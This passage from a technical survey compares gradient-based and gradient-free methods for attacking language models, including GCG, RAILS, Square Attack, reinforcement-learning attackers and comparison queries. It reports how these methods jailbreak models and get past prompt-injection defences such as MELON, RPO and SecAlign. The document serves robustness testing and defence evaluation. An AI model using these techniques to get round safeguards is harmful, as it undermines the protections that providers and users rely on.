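The ranking stayed fairly similar when the methods had less computation. Its correlation with the full ranking was 0.98 at a third of the computation and 0.91 at a tenth. At a thirtieth, the correlation fell to 0.58, so a test that short is a poor guide to the results of a long one. PAL came first at every budget.

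Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested the 14 algorithms on models that turn text into embeddings for search engines, where the goal was to make a planted passage match likely queries. The ranking of the algorithms had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking on the first task. Three gradient methods led again: PAL with a mean rank of 2.31, MAC with 2.48 and GCG with 3.14. On the first task, though, the best gradient-free method was close to GCG.

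### GCG without the shortlist

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* offers a more direct comparison. Its attack, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), is nearly the same as GCG without the shortlists. It tests a batch of random swaps at each step and, like GCG, moves to the candidate with the lowest loss, even if that loss is higher than the current one. It also records every candidate and its loss, and at the end it chooses suffixes from this record to try on the model.

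RAILS also changes the loss. The ordinary loss scores each target token as if the model had already written all the earlier ones. In the turnip example, "are" adds only 0.69 to the loss, although the model would almost never write the preceding "Turnips". A search can therefore lower the loss by making later tokens more likely, even if the model would almost never reach them.

The auto-regressive loss in RAILS prevents this. At each position, the algorithm checks which token the model considers most likely. After the first position where this differs from the target, every remaining target token adds a large constant C. With a probability of 0.02, "Turnips" is almost certainly not the model's first choice, so the loss is 3.91 + 2C. The search gets no credit for the rest of the sentence until the first word is right. RAILS combines this with the ordinary loss:

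$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

An equal-compute comparison on Llama 2 7B tested GCG against a reduced version of RAILS that used random swaps, the ordinary loss and one final suffix per request. With 20-token suffixes and 250,000 loss evaluations, the reduced RAILS succeeded on 42 ± 4% of requests and GCG on 45 ± 5%. The full version of RAILS reached 80%, and it still reached 77% without the auto-regressive loss, so most of the increase came from how it chooses and tries suffixes at the end, not from a better search.

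The researchers conclude that simple local search works as well as a gradient-based attack, but their experiment is probably too small to show that. Nearly all the success rates they report on open models are multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test set of 41 requests. If the equal-cost comparison used the same set, a difference of three percentage points is about one request. Given the margins of error, either method could be several percentage points better.

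A success rate after 250,000 evaluations is also a poor measure of speed. A search that finds a working suffix after 20,000 evaluations and one that takes 200,000 both count as successes. The gradient could make the search much faster on every request that either method eventually solves, and this comparison wouldn't show it. Ben-Tov and Sharif instead compared losses, which can keep falling after an attack has succeeded.

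The paper's main results, 90.2% for RAILS and 43.9% for GCG on the same model, do not compare the two methods at equal compute. The GCG figure comes from earlier work, and the full version of RAILS generated about 614,000 candidates per request and could try up to 20 of them on the model at the end.

Hayase and colleagues' attack needed perhaps 1.4 times as many queries without the gradient, which gives at least a rough idea of how much the gradient speeds up the search. In the idealised calculation, that factor corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04 between the gradient and the loss. The actual correlation may differ because the attack also used the position trick, but the result suggests that factors as high as 12 are not typical.

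### Random suffixes without a search

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared GCG with an even simpler attack, RandomToken. They mostly attacked classifiers, such as models trained to recognise spam. RandomToken adds ten random tokens to an email and checks whether the classifier misclassifies it. If not, the attack replaces all ten and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

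RandomToken is much weaker than the random searches described so far because it doesn't use the results of failed attempts. If one suffix in 1,000 fools the classifier, RandomToken needs 1,000 attempts on average, however close the earlier ones came. RAL and RAILS would keep a suffix that brought the classifier close to a mistake and try to improve it. Comparing GCG with RandomToken therefore measures the combined benefit of the gradient and the search, not what the gradient adds to a search that already uses the loss.

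Comparing the methods at an equal number of iterations would also be unfair to RandomToken. Howe and colleagues ran GCG with 128 candidates per iteration, so one iteration takes about as much compute as 131 forward passes, while a RandomToken iteration takes one. They therefore ran RandomToken for far more iterations. To compare models of different sizes, they measured the attack's compute in FLOPs and divided it by the compute used in the model's original training.

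Every attack's success rate, including RandomToken's, rose smoothly with computation. But GCG seems to find weaknesses that random suffixes rarely reveal. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers to resist RandomToken and then attacked them with GCG. GCG's success rate on the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but most of its attacks still worked, and the training helped larger models even less. Training on GCG's suffixes, by contrast, gave models of every size substantial protection against BEAST.

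### What counts as equal cost?

The ranking of two attacks can depend on whether they are given equal iterations, FLOPs or loss evaluations. With 500 iterations each, GCG would measure 256,000 losses and RAL only 16,000. GCG would probably win, largely because it had done 16 times as much work. With equal FLOPs, RAL can take 16 times as many steps as GCG, and the two get similar results. With equal numbers of loss evaluations, as in the RAILS comparison, GCG's backward passes aren't counted. This hardly matters with 512 candidates per step, but with 32 the gradient would add about 9% to the compute.

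FLOP counts also leave out running time and memory use. A GPU can evaluate many candidates in parallel, but each step has to wait for the result of the previous one. Eight thousand steps with 32 candidates can therefore take longer than 500 steps with 512, even though the arithmetic is the same. A backward pass also takes extra memory because it needs the intermediate values from the forward pass.

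Whether predicting gradients saves time overall depends on the number of attacks, because the predictor must be trained first. In the comparison between exact and predicted gradients, both versions of GCG ran for the same number of steps, and the measured speed-up excludes training time. For the one-step attacks on Qwen2.5-3B's embeddings, training took between 159 and 260 seconds, and predicting the gradients saved time overall only after about 1,300 to 2,100 attacks, depending on the training data and the requests. An attacker with just a few requests would save time by computing the gradients exactly.

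For an attacker without the weights, queries to the target model are usually the scarce resource. RAL uses a query for every candidate it tests, whereas PAL can first narrow the candidates down with a surrogate model. In the benchmark, Ben-Tov and Sharif used the target model itself as PAL's surrogate and counted all computation towards the limit, so PAL's lead there comes from gradients that a remote attacker wouldn't have. Gradients from a separate surrogate would be less accurate but would require no queries to the target.

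## When does each kind of search fail?

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, the best gradient-free search did about as well as GCG on average across four open models. On a particular system, however, one kind of search can fail almost completely while another succeeds, so a tester who runs only the failing one may wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

### Steps without a useful derivative

A backward pass needs a derivative for every step between the prompt and the loss. The software around a language model often includes steps that have no useful derivative, such as a filter that blocks suspicious messages.

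MELON, one of the defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked in *The Attacker Moves Second*, protects AI agents that read documents and use tools such as an email program. It guards against instructions that an attacker has hidden in the documents. MELON runs the agent once on the user's request and once on a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the user's request can't explain it, so MELON raises an alarm.

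A gradient-based search gets no direction from an alarm that is either on or off, because a tiny change to an embedding almost never switches it and the derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere. A gradient-free search can instead run the whole system and look at the result. The search used by Nasr and colleagues got past the defence MELON in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B without any information about the defence, and in 95% with a full description of it.

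An attacker with the weights can sometimes work around a missing derivative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied image classifiers f with a cleaning step g in front, which removes noise from the image. Such a step changes the image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x and its derivative is roughly 1. The attacker can therefore run the real cleaning step in the forward pass and treat it as if it did nothing in the backward pass:

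$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The forward pass has to include the real step. In experiments, replacing it in both passes made the attack many times less effective or stopped it from working. The method is harder to apply to a filter that rewrites text, because the new tokens may no longer line up with the old ones.

### Tokens that no text can produce

Converting text into tokens is another step without a derivative. GCG avoids it by swapping tokens directly, but some of the resulting sequences can't come from any text. The usual safeguard, which Hayase and colleagues also used, is to turn each candidate into text and back into tokens. According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG discards every candidate whose tokens change in the process, unless that would discard the whole batch.

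*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for robustness tests, shows that existing versions of this check miss some cases because they check only the suffix. If a request ends in "turn" and the suffix starts with "ip", the tokenizer may combine them into a single "turnip" token. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, a filter that also checks these boundaries caught on average 2% more impossible sequences than the existing filters. The difference appeared in 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters were impossible.

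The loss of such a candidate is correct for its tokens, but no customer can send those tokens. The problem comes from searching over tokens on a local model, so it also affects BEAST, which uses no gradient. An attacker who measures the loss through a provider's interface avoids the problem, because the provider's tokenizer splits the text before the loss is computed.

### Gradients that point nowhere

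A gradient can also exist but be useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, whose inventors had argued that they withstood even attackers with the model's weights. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design kept gradients from guiding an attack, although adversarial images still existed.

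The researchers found three causes and a remedy for each. Some defences contained a step without a proper derivative, which the attacker could replace with the approximation above. Others changed the image at random before classifying it, so each gradient described only one random version, and the attacker could average the gradient over many versions. The rest ran long chains of computation in which the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large, and the attacker could avoid the chain by searching over a different set of variables.

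These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. On four of the seven, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. The better of the two defences outside this group trained the classifier on adversarial images and kept 47% accuracy, even though its gradients worked normally.

Even an ordinary classifier can have vanishing gradients. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the gradient of the usual loss for an image x with the correct label y:

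$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where z_i is the classifier's raw score for class i and p_i is the resulting probability. If p_y is almost 1, every term is almost zero.

If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 points, p_y is 0.88 and the gradient is useful. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change which class the classifier chooses for any image, but it increases the lead to 200 points and shrinks 1 − p_y to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero at ordinary precision. The gradient then disappears, even though the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before.

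The remedy is a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. For a correctly classified image, Croce and Hein divide the correct class's lead over the runner-up by its lead over the third-placed class. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged.

### Why image researchers added a random search

Gradient-free attacks can avoid these problems in a different way. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares start large and shrink as the attack goes on. Each test measures the loss after a sizable change, so the slope of the loss at the current image doesn't matter.

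Gradient-based search can fail when a model's gradients are misleading. On a classifier of handwritten digits known to have this problem, one run of projected gradient descent, the standard attack on images, left the classifier with 69.2% accuracy, and 100 runs from different starting points left it with 36.0%. A single run of Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it with 2.4%.

Other gradient-free attacks did much worse on the same classifier. SignHunter left it with 94.9% accuracy, because it tries only the most extreme changes allowed. The bandit attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which estimates the gradient from loss values, left it with 32.4%. An estimate of a misleading gradient is also misleading, so an attack can fail even if it avoids the backward pass.

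Croce and Hein therefore included Square Attack in AutoAttack, a standard test that combines it with three gradient-based attacks. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. For 48 of 49 classifiers without random components, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the defence's inventors had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

The table shows the accuracy that four defences retained under each attack. Each defence is named after its paper's first author. The two gradient attacks differ only in their loss.

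| Defence | No attack | Gradient, usual loss | Gradient, scale-free loss | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 48.0% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Wang (randomised) | 82.4% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 78.6% |

Square Attack was the strongest attack against Xiao's defence. Against Pang's defence, a gradient attack with the usual loss made the classifier look almost perfectly robust, while the same attack with the scale-free loss reduced its accuracy to zero. The first attack therefore failed because of its loss, not because the gradient was missing.

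Square Attack did worst on Wang's defence, which can give the same image different scores each time it runs. Both kinds of attack averaged 20 measurements at every step to reduce the noise. Square Attack still got less information from each step, because an average of 20 losses tests only one change, whereas an average of 20 gradients gives a direction for every pixel. It also had only 1,000 steps here, because each one took 20 times as long.

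A defence can stop gradient attacks with misleading gradients and gradient-free attacks with randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) combined classifiers with masked gradients into randomised groups. Square Attack, which is gradient-free, could get past a single masked classifier but failed against the groups. One group kept 90.8% accuracy on a standard set of small colour images under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which contains only gradient attacks. The paper attributes this result to the masked gradients and doesn't present it as a record for robustness.

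Misleading gradients affect GCG less than they affect attacks on images. If its gradient is uninformative, GCG becomes a random local search. Continuous relaxations would be affected more because they follow the gradient at every step.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues applied the lesson from image classifiers to language models. They attacked 12 published defences using gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

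The gradient-based attack was ordinary GCG, which the researchers used against only one defence, RPO. RPO adds optimised text to the prompt to stop the model from giving harmful answers. Against RPO, GCG succeeded on 96% of requests and reinforcement learning on 98%. The researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence, so the study isn't a systematic comparison of the four families.

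Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" for language models and recommend methods that work directly with text, because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. That may be good advice for testers with limited time, but the one result with GCG does little to support it. In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues got a gradient-based optimiser past Meta-SecAlign in all 50 of their test cases. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded against the same defence 96% of the time, but its task was harder. It had to make an agent carry out unwanted actions, while Panfilov and colleagues only had to make the model print a word.

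In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes a text, receives the target model's answer and a score, and revises the text over five rounds. The researchers ran 32 sessions per test case and trained the attacking model to propose texts that scored better. They used this attack on four defences, and the score always included the target model's perplexity on a target string, which increases with the loss. The loss therefore guided these attacks too, but a trained language model chose the changes to the text instead of random swaps.

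The evolutionary search also used a language model to propose changes, but took its feedback from the target's answers. The researchers also invited people to attack the same defences in a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios common to both methods, the search solved 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario, while the participants collectively solved all 29.

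This comparison favours the human participants, because many of them tried each scenario while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three solved 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### When no swap lowers the loss

Some failures affect GCG and gradient-free searches alike, because both choose between candidates by their loss. Both searches make progress only if they can find a nearby suffix with a lower loss. When all the nearby suffixes have about the same high loss, the search moves without direction.

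When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, a defence that checks whether a piece of text can distract a model from a simple test task, the attacker's early proposals all received similarly low scores. Midway through training, the attacker found a few texts by chance that partly worked, and it then improved them quickly. Nasr and colleagues also warn against scoring a text only as a success or a failure, because every text then gets the same score until the first success, which reduces the attack to random guessing.

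A search can also get stuck in a local minimum, a suffix with a lower loss than all its neighbours but a higher loss than some suffixes further away. In practice, an attacker can rarely tell whether this has happened. GCG tests only a tiny share of a suffix's neighbours at each step, so a long run without improvement may only mean that swaps that lower the loss are rare.

The simplest remedy for a stuck search is to restart it from a different point. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that, against one defence for classifiers of handwritten digits, projected gradient descent cut accuracy to 62.4% in one run and to 4.1% after 10,000 restarts. Square Attack cut it to 6.1% in a single run. The evolutionary search against language models usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that several parallel runs would help more than a longer one.

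Another remedy is to accept a worse suffix now and then. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, add this to GCG with a method called simulated annealing. Instead of always taking the best candidate in a batch, their version, T-GCG, picks candidate b with probability

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{-\Delta_b/T}}{\sum_m e^{-\Delta_m/T}},$$

where Δ_b is the difference between its loss and the lowest loss in the batch. The temperature T controls how adventurous the search is. T-GCG also samples its shortlists at random, with better odds for tokens that the gradient favours.

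The researchers set the temperature T to a small multiple of the current loss. With their better multiplier, 0.005, a loss of 2 gives a temperature of 0.01. A candidate whose loss is 0.01 above the best is then 37% as likely to be chosen as the best one, but a candidate 0.1 above is only 0.005% as likely, so the search was still close to greedy. On a small Llama model, this setting raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured by a check for refusal phrases, but made no clear difference when GPT-4o judged the answers. Doubling the multiplier lowered success by both measures.

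### The starting point

A search can succeed or fail because of its starting suffix. Hayase and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 depended heavily on starting from a prompt filled with copies of the target string. A good start also helps Square Attack, which begins with vertical stripes of colour that many image classifiers are sensitive to. On a standard classifier, starting with stripes instead of at random lowered the median number of queries from 26 to 11.

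*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) gives a clear example from language models. The researchers saved copies of a Llama 3 model at several points during its training with SecAlign, an earlier relative of Meta-SecAlign. Ordinary GCG made progress against the earliest copies, but its chance of success levelled off near zero only a few copies later, and it failed on the finished model.

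The researchers then attacked the copies in order, starting each search with the suffix that had worked on the previous copy. This method, Checkpoint-GCG, succeeded on the finished model in the example they describe. A working suffix therefore existed, and GCG had failed because it started too far from it. Outside attackers rarely have copies from the middle of a model's training, but the company that trains the model has them and can use them for its own tests.

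### A low loss is not the goal

Even a search that minimises the loss perfectly can fail, because the attacker wants a complete answer and the loss usually measures only its opening words. Let p be the probability that the model begins with the target string. Let q be the probability that it goes on to comply after this opening, and r the probability that it complies after any other. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = p\,q + (1-p)\,r.$$

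The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model starts by agreeing. It doesn't depend on q, the probability that the attack succeeds after that start, or r, the probability that it succeeds after any other start. Suppose one suffix gives p = 0.9, q = 0.05 and r = 0. The model nearly always starts by agreeing but then usually refuses, so the attack succeeds 4.5% of the time. A second suffix gives p = 0.3, q = 0.6 and r = 0.1, and succeeds 25% of the time. Their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, so the search keeps the first suffix even though it succeeds less often.

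*AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that kept every candidate from each step of GCG and tried them all on the target model. Many worked despite a relatively high loss, and a low loss did not guarantee success.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* measured how much an attacker can gain from this. At the end of a run, RAILS chooses 100 of its past candidates, 50 with the lowest losses of the whole run and 50 that were the best at randomly chosen steps. The attacker runs the model on all 100, and a judge model reads the full answers. Up to 20 of the successful suffixes go on to the final test, where a different judge scores them.

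On Llama 2, this selection raised the success rate from 42% to at least 77%. A version with only one try in the final test still reached 78%, so the extra tries mattered little.

Testing 100 low-loss candidates accounts for much of the improvement. When the attacker chose all 100 by loss, about 78% of requests had at least one suffix that passed the first judge. The mixed selection raised this to 86%. Low-loss candidates tend to be near-copies from the same local minimum, so they often fail together. Candidates from other stages of the search give the attacker more independent chances.

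The same selection would probably help GCG, but the experiment didn't test the two together. The result therefore supports checking candidates against the real goal, but it isn't evidence that gradient-free search is better at reaching that goal.

### Better targets and better templates

An attacker can also change the goal of the search. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested eight such changes separately on Gemma 3 12B, with MAC as the search algorithm. Each version produced 45 suffixes, from 15 harmful requests and three random seeds. They then added each suffix to 100 new requests and calculated its average success score, which they call universality.

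Changing the loss helped little. One version scored the target token's lead over the highest-scoring other token instead of the target token's probability, and another added a term for the model's attention to the suffix. Both did slightly worse than the standard attack. A third version, which steered the model's internal activity away from refusal, did slightly better.

A better target string helped much more. Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the usual stock phrase with the answer from a jailbroken version of the same model, which raised median universality to more than 1.5 times that of the standard attack. This may be because the new target is closer to what the model would write once it complied, so a suffix that makes the target likely also makes the rest of the answer likely.

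Starting from a handwritten jailbreak more than doubled median universality, though the results varied much more between runs. The highest scores came from the handwritten template that Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used around their random search. Every suffix scored above 60% with it, mainly because of the template rather than the optimised suffix. A high success rate for a search inside such a template is therefore weak evidence that the search works.

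Automated scoring creates a similar problem in reinforcement learning. In the attack on a defence called StruQ, Nasr and colleagues wanted the model to print a chosen phrase. The attacker found that repeating the phrase many times made the model likely to echo it, which earned a high score but showed little about the defence. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring.

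### Do larger models resist GCG better?

The scoring method can also distort comparisons between models. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on three open models and scored the answers with a prefix check, which only looks for stock refusal phrases, and with GPT-4o as a judge. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Harmful requests, prefix check | Harmful requests, GPT-4o | Harmful coding requests, GPT-4o |
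|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not usable | 4.0% | 12.3% |

The prefix check overstated success by about 30 percentage points on the two small models. It didn't work at all on GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers and rarely uses stock refusals in its reasoning. The better results on coding requests suggest that models are worse at recognising harmful intent in code.

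The search succeeded less often on larger models, and Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more complicated loss landscapes. But the three models come from three companies and differ in their safety training as well as in size. The search was also short. It tried 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, about 8% of the total in a standard GCG run. A larger model might need a longer search, so the 4% success rate doesn't show how robust GPT-OSS-20B is.

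### What should a tester conclude?

If a gradient-free search breaks a model and a gradient-based one doesn't, the model isn't robust. Anyone with the weights can also run a gradient-free search, so extra access can't make an attacker weaker. Athalye and colleagues treat this pattern as a warning that the gradients are misleading. They list other signs of a faulty attack, such as a success rate that doesn't rise when the attacker is allowed to change more of the input.

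If only the gradient-based search succeeds, adversarial prompts exist but may be harder to find with queries alone. A tester should first check whether the gradient-free search failed because it ran too briefly or because of noise. Even if neither explains the failure, hiding the weights protects the model only until someone finds a better search method or a prompt that transfers from another model.

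If both kinds of search fail, the tester needs evidence that they could have succeeded. The tester can run them with the same budget on the same model without the defence, or aim for a harmless string such as "Turnips are lovely". The model has no reason to refuse to write this, so a search that can't make it do so may be too weak. The tester can also start from a suffix that worked on an earlier version, judge many candidates from each run by the model's full answers, and ask people to try finding prompts themselves.

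Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their actions before they read any untrusted text, because their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the scenarios. No matter how well an attacker optimises the text, it can't change a plan that the agent has already made. This protection follows from the agent's design, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the strength of any search. However, the design suits only tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

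## What if the model returns only text or a verdict?

Most of the searches described so far need a loss, which the attacker computes from the model's probabilities. Many interfaces return only a written answer, and some return only a verdict such as "blocked" or "allowed". The attacker can still change a suffix and try again, but usually can't tell whether the change helped.

### How little a refusal reveals

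Suppose the target string is again "Turnips are lovely", and an attack succeeds only if the model writes exactly that. The model does so once in 10,000 answers with one suffix and once in 1,000 with another. With one query per suffix, an attacker who sees the loss gets the values 9.21 and 6.91 and can pick the better suffix, while an attacker who sees only text will almost certainly get two answers that don't match the target. Even after 100 answers for each suffix, there is a 90% chance that the target hasn't appeared.

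If each query succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p queries on average. If p is 1 in 10,000, the average is 10,000 queries, but half of attackers would need fewer than about 6,900 and 5% would need more than 30,000. These figures are essentially the same if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and one random suffix in 10,000 works. A loss would let the attacker keep the suffixes that come closer to working, but with only a verdict, the search is much like the password check described earlier.

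The entropy of a yes/no result measures how much an attacker can learn from it:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If a query succeeds with probability p, its verdict gives the attacker an average of one bit of information when p = 1/2, but only about 0.0015 bits when p = 1/10,000, because the attacker already knew that the query would almost certainly fail.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measured how the number of queries an attack needs depends on what the interface reveals. Across seven models, attacks that adapt to the model's responses took about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer's text, about a hundred when they also saw the model's scores for each token, and a few dozen when they saw its full written reasoning. The number of queries was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated information leaked per query.

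Kaneko and Baldwin also state a lower bound of log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where ε is the acceptable chance of failure and I is the number of bits each query reveals. This bound can't be right in general. If one answer reveals a yes/no secret, I is one bit and a single query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of seven for ε = 1%. The trend they measured doesn't depend on the proof.

### Building a score from answers

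The most direct way to get a graded signal is to send the same prompt many times and count the successes. This works only if successes are fairly common, and even then it takes many queries. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 30% one takes roughly 150 answers per suffix, and distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000 takes more than 5,000. That is too many for a search that compares thousands of suffixes.

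Repeated sampling is more useful for measuring risk. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a method that makes a limited number of attempts per request, estimates how success probabilities vary between requests, and predicts the success rate for many more attempts. The variation matters because two attacks with the same average success rate on one try can have very different rates after many. Suppose one attack works 10% of the time on each of ten requests, while another always works on one request and never on the other nine. Both average 10% with one try per request, but with 50 tries, the first will probably succeed on all ten requests and the second still on only one.

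*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. With five attempts, the first attack's expected score falls to 0.001%, while the second stays at 10%. A single success therefore doesn't show that a prompt works reliably.

A judge model can instead grade each answer, so that a vague or partial answer scores higher than a flat refusal. This gives the attacker a score to improve with every query, but the score may not measure the right thing.

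*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) compared graded and yes/no scores using a trained agent that picks one of five ways to rewrite a prompt. The graded score was the similarity between the model's answer and a reference answer, and the yes/no score recorded only whether that similarity exceeded 0.7. The graded score did about four percentage points better on two Llama models, but on Qwen3-4B it reached 46.4%, compared with 63.1% for the yes/no score.

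The researchers suspect that graded scores help when successes are rare but can mislead when successes are common. When they put safety classifiers around the models, which made success harder, the graded score did better than the yes/no score in every combination. The experiment also somewhat favours the yes/no score, because an answer had to pass the same 0.7 threshold used for that score to count as a success.

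Judges that read the answers make mistakes too. In a human audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that leading judge models were on average no better than chance at evaluating answers to adversarial prompts. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated unaltered requests, a check for refusal phrases counted all of them as broken, the judge model counted half, and an informal manual review counted about 42%. These errors do more damage in a search than in a one-off test because the search keeps whatever scores highest, including answers the judge overrated.

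### Asking the target to compare two inputs

Zhang and colleagues get the graded signal from the target model itself. Their attack changes a photograph slightly until the model no longer recognises what it shows. They first asked the model to rate its confidence on a scale from 1 to 100, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B almost always answered 0, 5 or 95, so small improvements in the attack didn't show up.

Comparisons worked better. The researchers showed the model two versions of a picture and asked which was less likely to contain, say, a dog. They checked the replies against the model's actual probabilities. The model wrongly preferred the new version only when the two probabilities were nearly equal. It overlooked real improvements more often, but those misses only slow the search.

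For text, the method is random local search with a question in place of the loss:

1. The algorithm replaces a random stretch of the suffix with random tokens.
2. It shows the target model the old and new prompts and asks which is more likely to get an answer with a certain opening, such as "Turnips".
3. It keeps the new suffix if the model chooses it.
4. It submits the best suffix as an ordinary prompt to see whether it works.

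Models often treat a request to compare jailbreak prompts as harmless, even if they would refuse the request inside those prompts. But GPT-4o mini consistently refused to make the comparison, which left the attacker without a signal to guide the search. Zhang and colleagues suggest training other models to refuse such comparisons too.

The table gives the results for 50 harmful requests, with at most 200 queries per request. The search started from the handwritten templates that Andriushchenko and colleagues used.

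| Target model | Starting prompt | Search with probabilities | Search with comparisons | Average queries with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% | 79.3 |

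The templates helped on some models. When the attack started from only a random suffix, it still succeeded on every request with Llama-3.1-70B, but on Claude Sonnet 3.5 its success rate fell to 78% and its average number of queries rose to 27.9.

With so few queries, it is hard to say how much the comparisons contributed. The starting prompt already worked on 54% of requests with GPT-4 Turbo. If every new suffix had an independent 54% chance of working, at least one of six random suffixes would succeed 99% of the time without any comparison. Trying the same number of random suffixes would show how much the comparisons add, but the researchers compared their method only with the starting prompt and with a search that uses probabilities.

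They also tested 56 prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model processes. The search raised success rates from 23–42% to 55–88%, depending on the model. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 75.0% with comparisons and 76.8% with real probabilities, so seeing only text only slightly lowered the attacker's success rate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are easier to attack this way. Their image experiments, with 57 pictures and up to 1,000 queries each, clearly support this only for the Qwen2.5-VL models. Success there rose from 5.3% with 3 billion parameters to 21.0% with 7 billion and 47.4% with 72 billion. The smallest Qwen model always chose the first picture, even when the researchers swapped the order. Between the two Llama models, success rose from 26.3% to 28.1%, a difference of one picture. Among the Claude models,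 the small Haiku 3.5 was the easiest to fool, at 45.6%, compared with 14.0% for Sonnet 3.7 and 26.3% for Opus 4.

When the attacker could see real probabilities, the largest Qwen model was the hardest of the three to fool. The attack succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% and 96.5% for the smaller two, so the largest model wasn't less robust in general. It was easier to attack through comparisons because it was better at making them. A more capable model gives the attacker better feedback, but it can also be better at resisting the attack, as the drop in success rate from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4 suggests.

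### Attackers that learn across prompts

The searches above start again for every request. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning to train a model on many prompts, so that later attacks benefit from earlier ones. The attacking model proposes a changed text x′ for each text x and receives a reward r. It then adjusts its own weights θ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} r(x'_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log A_\theta(x'_i \mid x_i),$$

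where A_θ is the probability with which it proposes x′, and b is the number of examples. This makes highly rewarded proposals more likely. The gradient involves only the attacker's weights, so the target has to supply nothing but the reward.

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Both the target and the attacker were versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. During training, the attacker replaced tokens at random positions, and its reward was the drop in the target's confidence in the correct answer. The trained attacker deleted each token in turn to find the three that mattered most, then tried up to 40 replacements for each.

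The target's accuracy fell to 2.03% on one standard dataset, with an average of 13 queries per text, and to below 1% on two others, with 15 and 16 queries. But the attacker had access to the target's probabilities, so this is a loss-only attack. On the first dataset, four attacks that used only the predicted label lowered accuracy further, to 1.30%, but took 1,000 queries. Training accounts for only part of the result, since the same procedure with an untrained BERT as the attacker lowered accuracy to 5.73% with 18 queries.

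The 13 queries don't include training. If training takes T queries and each attack takes another c, then n attacks cost

$$\frac{T}{n}+c$$

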